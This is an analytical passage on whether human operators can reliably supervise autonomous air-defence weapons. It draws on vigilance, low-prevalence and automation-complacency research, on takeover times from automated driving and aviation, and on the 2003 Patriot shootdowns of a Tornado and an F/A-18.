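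Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will prove sufficient, and think that several causes operate at once, in proportions that vary with the task. The disagreement between theories matters most to an air-defence commander when choosing a remedy, because rewards or threats may do little for a crew whose capacity for effort has run down, and a crew that has correctly learned that nothing happens may not benefit much from rest. All the theories are consistent with breaks helping in some circumstances, and armed forces can test breaks directly without settling which theory is right.

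### Whether the laboratory creates the problem

The psychologist Peter Hancock objects to treating the vigilance decrement as a human deficiency. His paper *In search of vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) calls it "iatrogenic", a medical term for an illness caused by treatment. He argues that somebody else decides what counts as a signal and compels operators to stare at an empty display waiting for it. When they respond less, they are adjusting sensibly to bad conditions that they have to endure, which also helps explain why long watches are stressful. Hancock concludes that blaming the operator is a mistake and that designers should stop creating such jobs.

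This objection does little to support the case for supervised weapons. An army that posts someone at a console for eight hours imposes the same kind of watch as the experimenter did, so it should expect the same result. Hancock's argument does require changing the word "cannot" in the third premise, because people may be able to attend for hours to something they find worthwhile and still fail to attend to a display that rarely makes the effort worthwhile.

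Animal experiments suggest that the cause is not limited to people who resent a dull job. Klein and Feltmate cite jumping spiders, whose responses decline much as human ones do, and rats, which also show a decline. Caffeine reduced the decline in both species. But these results also fit Hancock's idea of adaptation, since ignoring something that never matters would be as sensible for a spider as for a person. Dolphins are an exception. They kept detecting tones for 120 hours, probably because they can sleep with half the brain at a time.

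Laboratory results may also not apply to real work. The classic experiments gave people around 30 signals an hour, whereas a wrong engagement happens once in 1,500 days at the invented battery described earlier. Laboratory participants have nothing at stake, and many experimenters have altered the task to suit their statistics, for example by making signals fainter so that people would produce enough false alarms to analyse. Harry Jerison, an early vigilance researcher, objected in the 1970s that such changes might remove what made the task worth studying.

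The decline in attention also occurs outside laboratories. Mackworth's research began with a failure that had already occurred at sea. About half of the 30 or so studies that Swets reviewed in the 1970s came from industry, where inspectors also detected fewer faults as a session went on. But unlike factory inspectors, a battery crew may face incoming missiles, and fear may keep it alert for longer or wear it out sooner. Only studies of air-defence crews and drone operators can show which effect fear has.

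### Missing things because they are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a session, so time on watch is only part of the difficulty. In a 1969 experiment, Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed people rows of six disks and asked them to report any row with one disk slightly larger than the rest. As the share of such rows rose from 2% to 36%, both hits and false alarms increased.

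People miss targets more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The best-known demonstration is *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, which Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published in 2005. Participants looked for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did, although the tools were no harder to see.

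Signal detection theory implies that some of it is reasonable. If p is the share of events that are signals, the threshold that minimises the total cost of errors is

c = ln[ (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ] / d′.

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and half of the events are signals, the best threshold for the invented watcher with a d′ of 2.93 is 0, and the watcher misses about 7% of the signals. If only one event in 50 is a signal, the best threshold rises to 1.33 and the watcher misses about 45% of the signals, with no loss of ability or attention. At that signal rate, the best threshold returns to 0 only if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

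Whether a wrong engagement is much worse than a needless veto depends on the situation. Holding fire on a distant, ambiguous aircraft may do little harm, but doing so on what turns out to be a ballistic missile could kill the people the battery protects. An operator who considers both possibilities has good reason to be reluctant to veto, and so will let more wrong engagements through.

Later tests have mostly confirmed the effect, but Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that it largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggested that many misses were hasty key presses. Wolfe's group then used harder pictures and found that people missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. A Patriot crew has a limited chance to correct a mistake, since it can abort a missile in flight.

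The effect also occurs among professionals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a breast-screening clinic, where fewer than one case in a hundred has cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. This is stronger evidence than the luggage experiment about trained people with serious responsibilities, though radiologists have more time to decide than the few seconds weapon operators have.

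Even these studies use targets that are common by air-defence standards. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues, in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, compared target rates of 10%, 15% and 20% among 56 people watching a stream of images. Which rate applies to an operator depends on what counts as an event. An operator who scans every track on the display all day is looking for something that almost never occurs, while one who examines only the objects the weapon selects faces, in the invented example, one wrong selection in 50, a rate between Wolfe's two lower ones. On this point at least, waiting for the weapon to select a target is better than watching constantly.

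### Monitoring a machine that is usually right

In the experiments so far, people looked for the signals themselves. The operator of an autonomous weapon instead checks a machine that does the looking. The machine's good record gives the operator grounds for attending to something else, which is another reason to miss an error. Automation complacency means checking a machine less than its actual reliability warrants.

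*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on course and managed its fuel by hand, while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

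For some participants, the automated routine's reliability stayed constant, and it detected either 14 or 9 of every 16 malfunctions. For others, it switched between those levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability caught about 33% of the automation's failures on average, compared with 82% for those with changing reliability.

The difference lay between steady and changing reliability. Some people in the constant-reliability group had a routine that missed 7 of 16 malfunctions and so deserved close checking, yet its consistency alone seems to have been enough to make them stop looking. The same could happen to a crew whose weapon behaves the same way for months, so the crew's trust is not reliable evidence that the weapon deserves it.

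When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught the routine's failures very efficiently, regardless of how its reliability varied. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and likewise found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

Complacency arises mainly when operators have other tasks, while the vigilance decrement appears even when they have nothing else to do. A Patriot operator is mainly at risk of the decrement on a quiet night and of complacency during a raid, when there are radio calls to answer and several tracks to identify. Taking away all other duties would reduce complacency but make the watch duller, so a commander can't avoid both problems just by changing how busy the crew is.

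The 1993 experiment was a limited model of weapons because its automation failed often. Even the more reliable version missed two malfunctions in every ten-minute block. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman therefore made the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. People were less likely to catch the failure if it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten, and less likely to catch it if they had other tasks. One failure in half an hour is still far from one failure in years, but the result shows that people can miss a machine's first mistake within half an hour of starting to watch it.

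In both experiments the automation failed by doing nothing, so participants had to notice the malfunction unprompted. A supervised weapon that picks the wrong target normally marks it on the display, so its operator knows where to look and must decide whether to disagree. That makes the error easier to notice, but it exposes the operator to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite available evidence against it.

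### When checking less is rational

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected in the early 2000s that experiments like these do not prove complacency. Anyone monitoring several things must look at them in turn. The best plan is to look more often at whatever changes quickly or fails often, and rarely at a machine that hardly ever fails. Even a person who follows this plan perfectly will miss some failures because they are looking elsewhere. Moray argued that to show complacency, researchers must work out how often an ideal monitor would check, and then show that people check less often.

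*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a model for detecting complacency in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated. The model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention. The best strategy was the same whether the automation was reliable or not, so in that setting a good record did not justify checking less. When the researchers applied the model to existing data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had divided their attention in a way that carried a higher penalty. This is some support for the claim that reliable automation makes people complacent, although a higher penalty can come from looking at the wrong moments as well as from looking too seldom.

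Moray's point is strongest for the quiet hours of a watch. Suppose that constant full attention at the hypothetical battery would raise the chance of stopping a wrong engagement from 40% to 80%, and that wrong engagements arise once every 36,000 hours on average. Preventing one more of them would then take an average of 90,000 hours of full attention. An operator who kept this up on every shift for two years would have about a 6% chance of making any difference.

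Operators who relax under these conditions can be acting rationally, because they bear the strain of watching and will almost certainly never see the benefit. The air force whose aircraft are at risk has more to lose. If the extra effort were worth 50 dollars an hour, preventing one wrong engagement would cost 4.5 million dollars, far less than the price of a modern fighter, even before counting its crew. Operators can therefore have good reason to check less often than the safety of the people in the aircraft requires.

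The objection is much weaker once the weapon has selected a target. If 1 selection in 50 is wrong and a check raises the chance of catching the error by 50 percentage points, one check in a hundred prevents a wrong engagement. At that rate, a check that takes a few seconds is worthwhile unless the delay lets a real missile through. An operator who has time to examine a selection but doesn't is complacent by Moray's standard too.

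His standard also assumes that the operator knows how reliable the machine is. Crews learn this mostly from quiet periods and exercises, but a weapon can be far less reliable in a crowded sky or against unfamiliar aircraft. An operator who checks as often as before may then be checking too rarely. Hawley and colleagues add that operators who hand a task over to automation lose skill at it, so they may miss the machine's mistake even when they check at the right time.

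An accident alone cannot show that a crew was complacent. To judge that, investigators would need to know what the operators looked at before the accident, how often they looked, and what they had reason to believe about the weapon's reliability in those conditions.

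## What goes wrong in the switch from watching to intervening

An operator who has relaxed can still prevent a wrong engagement by assessing the situation after the weapon selects a target. The fourth premise of the dilemma is that people who try this often misread the scene or run out of time. Most of the evidence comes from drivers of automated cars and from airline pilots, who also supervise automation for long periods and may have to take over at short notice.

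### From the alert to the stop button

Suppose that a battery is in automatic mode on a quiet night and the computer selects a friendly aircraft on its way home. To save the aircraft, the operator has to:

1. notice that the weapon has selected a target;
2. find that target's track on the display;
3. rebuild situation awareness;
4. judge whether the computer has classified the track correctly;
5. choose whether to stop the engagement;
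6. press the right control for the right track.

The third step has several parts. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, divide situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. An operator who looks up at an alarm regains perception almost at once, because the symbol is on the screen. Comprehension takes longer because it depends on what happened before the alarm, such as where the aircraft came from and whether a neighbouring unit has already asked about it. An operator who hasn't been following the track must get this history from the display, a colleague or the radio while the veto window runs down.

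Someone who has to work out quickly what is happening may also get it wrong. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, hundreds of alarms went off in a very short time. According to Cummings and colleagues, the operators coped by concentrating on several wrong hypotheses and ignoring some of the information that didn't fit. The computer's label for a track gives a weapon operator a hypothesis from the start.

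The steps can overlap, since an operator can reach for the button while still reading the display, so only the total time matters. This time, T, runs from the weapon's selection of the target until the stop command takes effect, including any relay between posts. The operator prevents a wrong engagement only if T is no longer than the veto window, W, and the operator's judgement is correct.

Cummings and colleagues put W at about 15 seconds for Patriot in automatic mode. They consider this too short to rule out the false targets that Patriot's radar can show when batteries stand close together, and to check by other means whether an aircraft is friendly.

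### Why averages mislead

A designer might measure T in trials, find that the average fits within the window and conclude that the operator is in control. This can be badly wrong, because some responses take far longer than the average. A lognormal distribution is a common model for such times. Their logarithms follow a bell curve, so the times themselves can't fall below zero but have a long tail on the slow side. If m is the median time and s is the standard deviation of the logarithms, the chance of missing the window is

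P(T > W) = 1 − Φ( ln(W/m) / s ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

A hypothetical operator has lognormal response times, with a median of 8 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5, and must intervene within 10 seconds. The probability of responding in time is Φ(ln(10/8)/0.5) ≈ Φ(0.45) ≈ 0.67, so the operator is too late about 33% of the time. This happens even though the median and the mean, which is 8 × exp(0.5²/2) or about 9.1 seconds, are both under 10 seconds.

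The table shows the share of late responses for this operator and for one who has been following the scene and needs half as long to respond.

| Veto window | Median of 8 seconds | Median of 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 72% | 21% |
| 10 seconds | 33% | 3% |
| 15 seconds | 10% | 0.4% |
| 20 seconds | 3% | less than 0.1% |

The Houthi missile that came within a nautical mile of the Gravely would have needed roughly six seconds to reach the ship. With that much time, even the better-prepared operator is late one time in five. The slower operator would need a window of almost 26 seconds, more than three times the median, to be late only 1% of the time.

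An operator who responds in time may still judge wrongly, and some operators may not respond at all. Suppose that the slower operator fails to respond 5% of the time and judges correctly in 80% of the responses that come in time. With a 10-second window, the chance of preventing a wrong engagement is 0.95 × 0.67 × 0.80, or about 51%. Responding faster might not help, because it leaves the operator less time to judge correctly.

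### How long drivers need

The largest set of measurements comes from driving simulators. The car drives itself, often while the participant reads or plays a game, until it signals the participant to take over or a hazard appears. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies, nearly all in simulators, with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

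Much of this range reflects how much time the drivers had. In one study people took 0.87 seconds on average to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign, while in another they took 19.8 seconds to respond after a 60-second countdown began. Drivers who aren't in a hurry check their mirrors and adjust their seats first. The 2.72-second figure is therefore not a fixed human limit. If weapon operators behave the same way, they will use part of any extra time in the veto window to respond more slowly and perhaps more carefully.

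Comparisons within the same study isolate causes better. Drivers were about 1 second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. They were 1.3 seconds slower when holding a device such as a phone, and 1.2 seconds slower when their eyes had been closed beforehand. They responded 1.4 seconds faster to requests that used a sound or vibration than to purely visual ones. The figures for anticipation, closed eyes and type of request each come from five or fewer studies.

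The delay at the first takeover is especially relevant to weapons. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in several conditions, so many of the recorded times came from drivers who had recently practised. Each operator at the invented battery described earlier would face a wrong engagement about once in 12 years, so nearly every wrong engagement would be the operator's first.

The averages also leave out the worst cases, because the studies excluded participants who never reacted from the mean. Zhang and colleagues add that collision risk depends on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and they decline to say what time budget would be safe.

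A newer review of 100 articles on how much warning a car should give, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), found that experimenters had recommended between 5 and 15 seconds. Drivers in those experiments first deliberately moved the wheel or brake after an average of 2.65 seconds, and the recommended warnings left them about 6 seconds more. In a 2013 study by Gold and colleagues, drivers given a 7-second warning, a common choice in experiments, still had poor situation awareness.

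Liang and colleagues also attribute the differences in takeover time mainly to the time drivers take before they act deliberately, which varies a good deal between scenarios, while the time they need to get their hands and feet ready changes little. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. The physical action was much the same, but drivers in dense traffic had more vehicles to take into account. A crowded sky could slow an air-defence operator for the same reason.

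Some takeover times from real cars are shorter. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The cars had test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the figures suggest that an attentive supervisor can respond quickly. But they are averages, and they are little help in predicting how fast someone would respond after watching an empty display for five hours.

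Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, recorded 364 ordinary drivers supervising cars that controlled their own steering and speed. This is closer to supervised mode than most simulator studies, because the drivers often have to decide for themselves that something is wrong. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was shorter in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch on average.

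The danger can keep growing after a person has taken control. The drivers didn't necessarily make things worse, since a car that is closing on another keeps closing until someone brakes hard enough.

### Why supervisors understand less

People who supervise a task tend to understand it less well than people who perform it. Researchers call the resulting difficulty in taking over the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, using a navigation task and an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. The settings ranged from participants doing everything by hand to the program doing everything. In one intermediate setting, the program acted if the person agreed, which resembles approval mode. In another, it acted unless the person objected, which resembles supervised mode.

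The program then failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Participants kept more of their awareness under intermediate levels of automation than under full automation, so taking part in the decisions helped them stay aware.

Endsley and Kiris thought that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who work out a route themselves have to compare the alternatives, so they learn why one is better. They don't need to do this when a program chooses for them. An operator could therefore pay attention to the display for a whole watch and still understand the air picture less well than a colleague who sorts the tracks by hand. Constant attention would then save time on noticing and finding the target, but the operator might still have much of the work of understanding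 it left to do.

Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes a more general "automation conundrum", in which operators become less aware of the situation, and less likely to be able to take over, as a system becomes more capable and reliable. Improving a weapon's software would therefore reduce wrong engagements but also make the operator less likely to stop those that remain.

Experiments with experts give this idea less support. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments concluded that more automation improves routine performance but reduces situation awareness and makes people perform worse when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Three of those four measured situation awareness, and none found that it fell. Only one, with air traffic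 controllers, measured how well people did the main task by hand after the automation failed, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning's own results, from licensed nuclear plant operators, showed that situation awareness improved as the plant's procedures became more automated.

In a later, fuller challenge, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested for the predicted trade-offs with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator and found none.

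These results are a good reason not to assume that trained crews will have the same difficulties as students. But they may not apply to weapon operators, who may have ten seconds to act, whereas plant operators often have minutes to diagnose a fault. Experiments with few experts can also miss a moderate effect. Even good situation awareness does not guarantee that an operator will act correctly, and some operators will act correctly with a poor grasp of the scene. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and performance.

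### Sudden work and surprise

An alarm can also make an idle operator very busy. *Workload Transition*, a 1993 report by a US National Research Council panel, examined crews, such as tank crews, that wait for long periods and then face an emergency. The panel found little research on the transition itself, so it drew mostly on studies of vigilance, sleep loss, stress, decision-making and teamwork. A crew may already be tired from waiting when it has to understand a new situation, divide up the work and communicate under pressure.

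Cummings and colleagues similarly argue that in military operations generally, good performance matters most when a burst of activity begins, which is also when the operator is overloaded and still getting oriented. They also describe a simulation of supervising several Tomahawk cruise missiles at once, in which performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. That experiment tested heavy workload rather than a sudden change, so it shows only part of what a crew would face at the start of a raid.

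Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed in 2002 that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little, and can't expand fast enough to meet a sudden demand. If this idea, called malleable attentional resources theory, is correct, operators roused by an alarm would have less capacity than usual just when they needed the most, however hard they tried.

To test the theory, Young and Stanton had people drive a simulator with different amounts of automation and compare pairs of rotated figures when they had attention to spare. The researchers divided the number of correct answers by the time drivers spent looking at the figures. This rate was lower when the automation did more of the driving, which Young and Stanton interpreted as a loss of capacity. Another explanation is that drivers with little else to do felt free to look at each figure for longer.

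Later evidence doesn't settle the matter. Saxby, Matthews and colleagues reported in 2013 that people responded more slowly to an emergency after monotonous automated driving. The theory predicts this, but fatigue or loss of interest could also explain it. If low demand shrinks capacity, a conversation or a mental puzzle might speed up takeovers by keeping drivers occupied. Such tasks had no significant effect on takeover time in the model of Zhang and colleagues, although distraction could have cancelled out a benefit. Supervising a car also may not always be undemanding. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies find workload similar to that of ordinary driving. A slow switch is likely for other reasons, so the fourth premise doesn't depend on this theory.

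Surprise can disrupt even skilled people who are wide awake. Researchers distinguish it from startle, which is a reflex triggered by something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm. Surprise occurs when events contradict a person's expectations. An operator whose weapon has made no mistakes in two years may be surprised by a mistake without being startled.

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) put 18 airline pilots through familiar emergencies in a simulator, including a stall and an engine failure. The pilots performed well when the emergencies came as practised, but when the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were slower and varied much more from pilot to pilot. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) similarly found that airline pilots had more trouble following the stall recovery procedure when the stall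 surprised them.

These pilots were experts carrying out drilled procedures, so their results are more relevant to trained soldiers than those of many driving experiments. The results also suggest that a crew could pass every announced exercise and still respond badly to the first real error.

### The mistakes that result

A failed switch can lead to several different mistakes, and a measure that prevents one may have no effect on another or make it more common.

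| Mistake | What the operator does | Result in supervised mode |
|---|---|---|
| No response | Fails to notice the selection, or freezes | A wrong engagement goes ahead |
| Late response | Makes the right decision after the window has closed | A wrong engagement goes ahead, though the operator may prevent the next one |
| Approval by default | Looks at the target but accepts the computer's label without weighing the evidence | A wrong engagement goes ahead |
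| Stopping a correct engagement | Vetoes an attack on a real threat | The threat gets through unless there is time to engage it again |
| Acting on the wrong track | Stops one engagement when meaning to stop another | A wrong engagement goes ahead, and a real threat may get through |
| Acting in the wrong mode | Believes the weapon will wait for approval when it won't | The weapon fires while the operator is still deciding |

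A commander can't tell from a record of button presses how well a crew in supervised mode is supervising. Operators don't press the stop button when they fail to respond, when they approve by default, or when they check a target carefully and rightly accept the computer's choice. In approval mode each attack leaves a record of consent, but the record is the same whether the operator thought about the target or agreed out of habit.

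Pressure to respond faster can replace late responses with rash ones. Some of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed found that drivers with little time responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering violently. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), which covers the use of smells and sounds to warn drivers, likewise cautions that a warning can shorten response time and still lead to abrupt braking. Operators ordered to veto more quickly would probably be late less often but stop more correct engagements.

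Mode errors are well known in aviation. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. A presentation by SA Technologies, a company that works on situation awareness, lists the crash as a possible mode error, in which the crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of an angle of 3.3 degrees. Patriot operators could make the same kind of mistake, because doing nothing prevents an attack in semi-automatic mode but permits it in automatic mode. An operator who has just come on shift, or who was busy when a colleague changed the setting, could get the mode wrong while understanding the target perfectly.

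### Whether stopping is easier than taking the wheel

A defender of supervised weapons can reply that the driving studies exaggerate the problem, because a driver has to resume steering and braking in traffic, while a weapon operator only has to press a button. Some evidence supports this. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms to the controls than to perceive and understand the request, whereas a weapon operator can keep a hand beside the button. The 0.87-second average for braking at a red stop sign also suggests that people can react very quickly when they know in advance what to do.

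The reply is sound when stopping is safe. Suppose a loitering munition selects a lorry and the operator can send the munition round for another pass. The operator can call off the attack because of a doubt alone and identify the lorry afterwards, so most of the work of understanding the scene can wait until after the veto window. An air-defence crew can sometimes do the same with a distant aircraft. If an interceptor launched 40 seconds later would still reach the aircraft in time, the crew can stop the engagement and use those 40 seconds to check.

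When an incoming missile is close to its target, the crew can't wait, because the missile will hit if the weapon doesn't fire in time. A mistaken veto can then kill as many people as a wrong engagement, so the operator has to understand the situation before pressing the button. Pressing it is as easy as before, but understanding the situation now takes most of the time.

The difference can be expressed through the costs of the two mistakes. Let p be the probability that the weapon has selected the wrong target, A the harm done by attacking a wrong target, and H the harm done by holding fire against a real threat. Stopping leads to less expected harm when pA > (1 − p)H, or equivalently when

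p > H / (A + H).

If wrongly holding fire does a hundredth as much harm as a wrong engagement, this threshold is about 1%. At the invented battery, 1 selection in 50 is wrong, so p is 2% before the operator has looked at anything. That is above the threshold, so the operator should stop every engagement and check it afterwards. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and a veto is justified only if the operator finds evidence within the window that is more than 49 times as likely to appear with a wrong target as with a real threat.

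In the first case there is little reason to use supervised mode. If the operator should hold every attack until someone has checked the target, approval mode does this without relying on anyone's reflexes. Militaries use supervised mode mainly against incoming attacks that are too fast for approval, when holding fire is usually dangerous. The reply is therefore strongest in cases where militaries could use approval mode instead.

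Stopping an engagement is less risky if a second line of defence stands behind the crew, or if the missile seems to be heading for empty ground. A single button that halts all engagements would be easier to use than one that requires the operator to pick out a track, but pressing it during a raid would stop the defence against every other missile as well.

### What drivers and pilots can tell us about weapon crews

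Research on cars and cockpits is a better guide to what slows people down than to how many seconds a weapon operator will need. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that driving simulators may show the direction of an effect correctly even if response times differ on real roads. Weapon operators will probably also respond more slowly when an event is unexpected, when it is the first of its kind they have met, and when the scene is crowded, and their response times will probably have a long tail.

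Weapon operators could need more or less time than drivers. An air-defence operator should take longer to understand the situation, because the symbols on the screen may not show what distinguishes a friendly aircraft from an enemy one, whereas a driver sees a familiar scene in which a stopped lorry is plainly a hazard. But military operators have more training for the task than most drivers, and a colleague may notice what they miss. A crew can lose that advantage if a decision has to pass from one post to another.

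Little direct evidence exists on how weapon crews switch from watching to intervening. Cowen and Williams (2021) wrote in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, a paper for a NATO conference on air and space power, that how supervisors can quickly retake control of weapons still needed in-depth analysis. They were considering defence against hypersonic weapons, which would leave crews even less time than most missiles they face now.

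A convincing experiment would be expensive because each crew could supply only one observation. The crew would have to sit through hours of quiet at a realistic console and then face one unannounced error in target selection, and a second error would be less of a surprise. Even if 60 crews took part and all of them stopped the engagement in time, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 5%, since at that rate there is still about a 5% chance that all 60 would succeed. Testing a few crews many times would be cheaper, but it would mostly measure how well people respond to an error they have learned to expect.

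## Evidence from air-defence crews and drone operators

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. These accidents are behind General Vane's question about vigilance. They are only partly examples of what happens when a crew watches a machine it trusts, though writers on autonomous weapons often cite them that way.

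### The British Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait shortly before three in the morning on 23 March. It had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

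The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot marked the Tornado with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at them. The system then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, so they fired.

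Several things that could have corrected the mistake had already failed:

- Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, so it was very broad, and a Tornado coming in to land fitted it. The inquiry thought the definition should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The inquiry found no firm evidence that it had answered a single challenge during the whole mission.
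- Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded those codes into the battery's equipment.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, and they saw little of the wider air picture.
- The planners who set the return routes had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

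Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). The American investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

A lack of time does not explain this accident well. A minute is four times the 15 seconds that Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan gave for Patriot in automatic mode. The hypothetical operator in the previous section, who needs 8 seconds on average to respond, would miss a one-minute window only about 3 times in 100,000. According to the Ministry of Defence, if the crew had held fire a little longer, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the symbol had been correct, the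 crew could have been killed while they waited.

It isn't clear which mode the battery was using. The Ministry describes the crew as launching the missile, which sounds like approval mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers that reviewed Patriot's performance for the Pentagon, describes the batteries' wartime operation as "largely automatic". In either mode, the crew would have had the same symbol and missing IFF reply to go on.

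### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before Patriot fired again. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers in standby, so that nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. This turned supervised mode into a makeshift approval mode. Its weakness was that crews now used the same order to prepare a launcher and to approve firing.

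On 2 April the arrangement failed as follows:

1. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track, which Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. There was no missile.
2. The tactical director at the battalion post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare for an engagement.
3. The batteries below were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.
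4. As the interceptor neared the predicted meeting point, it switched on its own seeker to find the ballistic missile. It found the F/A-18 instead.

Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. He also doubts the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

This was a kind of mode error that even an alert operator can make. The director had noticed the track and was responding to it. If the director had dozed off and given no order, the launchers would have stayed in standby and the F/A-18 would not have been shot down. Inattention in supervised mode usually lets the system fire. The standby procedure reversed that effect, but it was not obvious to everyone what an active response would now do.

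The director could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. The Army's board of inquiry decided that the director had enough evidence to do so and recommended a formal reprimand. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and the finding was an obvious case of hindsight bias. If the board was right about the evidence, this part of the accident most resembles the vigilance dilemma, because someone had to reinterpret a track within seconds. But a director who had not meant to fire would first have had to realise that a missile was in the air.

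The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then forbade them to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get that authorisation. Hawley writes that the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

### Hawley's diagnosis

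Vane complained of a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot operators and an "absolute trust in automation" when he asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006, *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*). Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train. They blamed the crews much less than Vane's wording suggests.

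In Armed Forces Journal, Hawley described two failings with Patriot. Its designers had automated every function they could and left the operators with whatever remained, which he called "undisciplined automation". Crews had also relied too heavily on the machine, which he called "automation misuse". He traced the misuse to decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders had made years before, and concluded that the crews had done what the Army taught them to do.

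His larger explanation is the "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and fully reliable automation, a phrase he takes from the design writer Donald Norman. Patriot's software is brittle: it handles clear cases well and ambiguous ones badly. The ambiguous cases therefore fall to operators who have watched the machine handle the clear ones and have had little practice at judging for themselves. Hawley and colleagues call this a Catch-22, because the Army automates a decision that it thinks the machine makes better than a person, then relies on a person to recognise when the machine is wrong.

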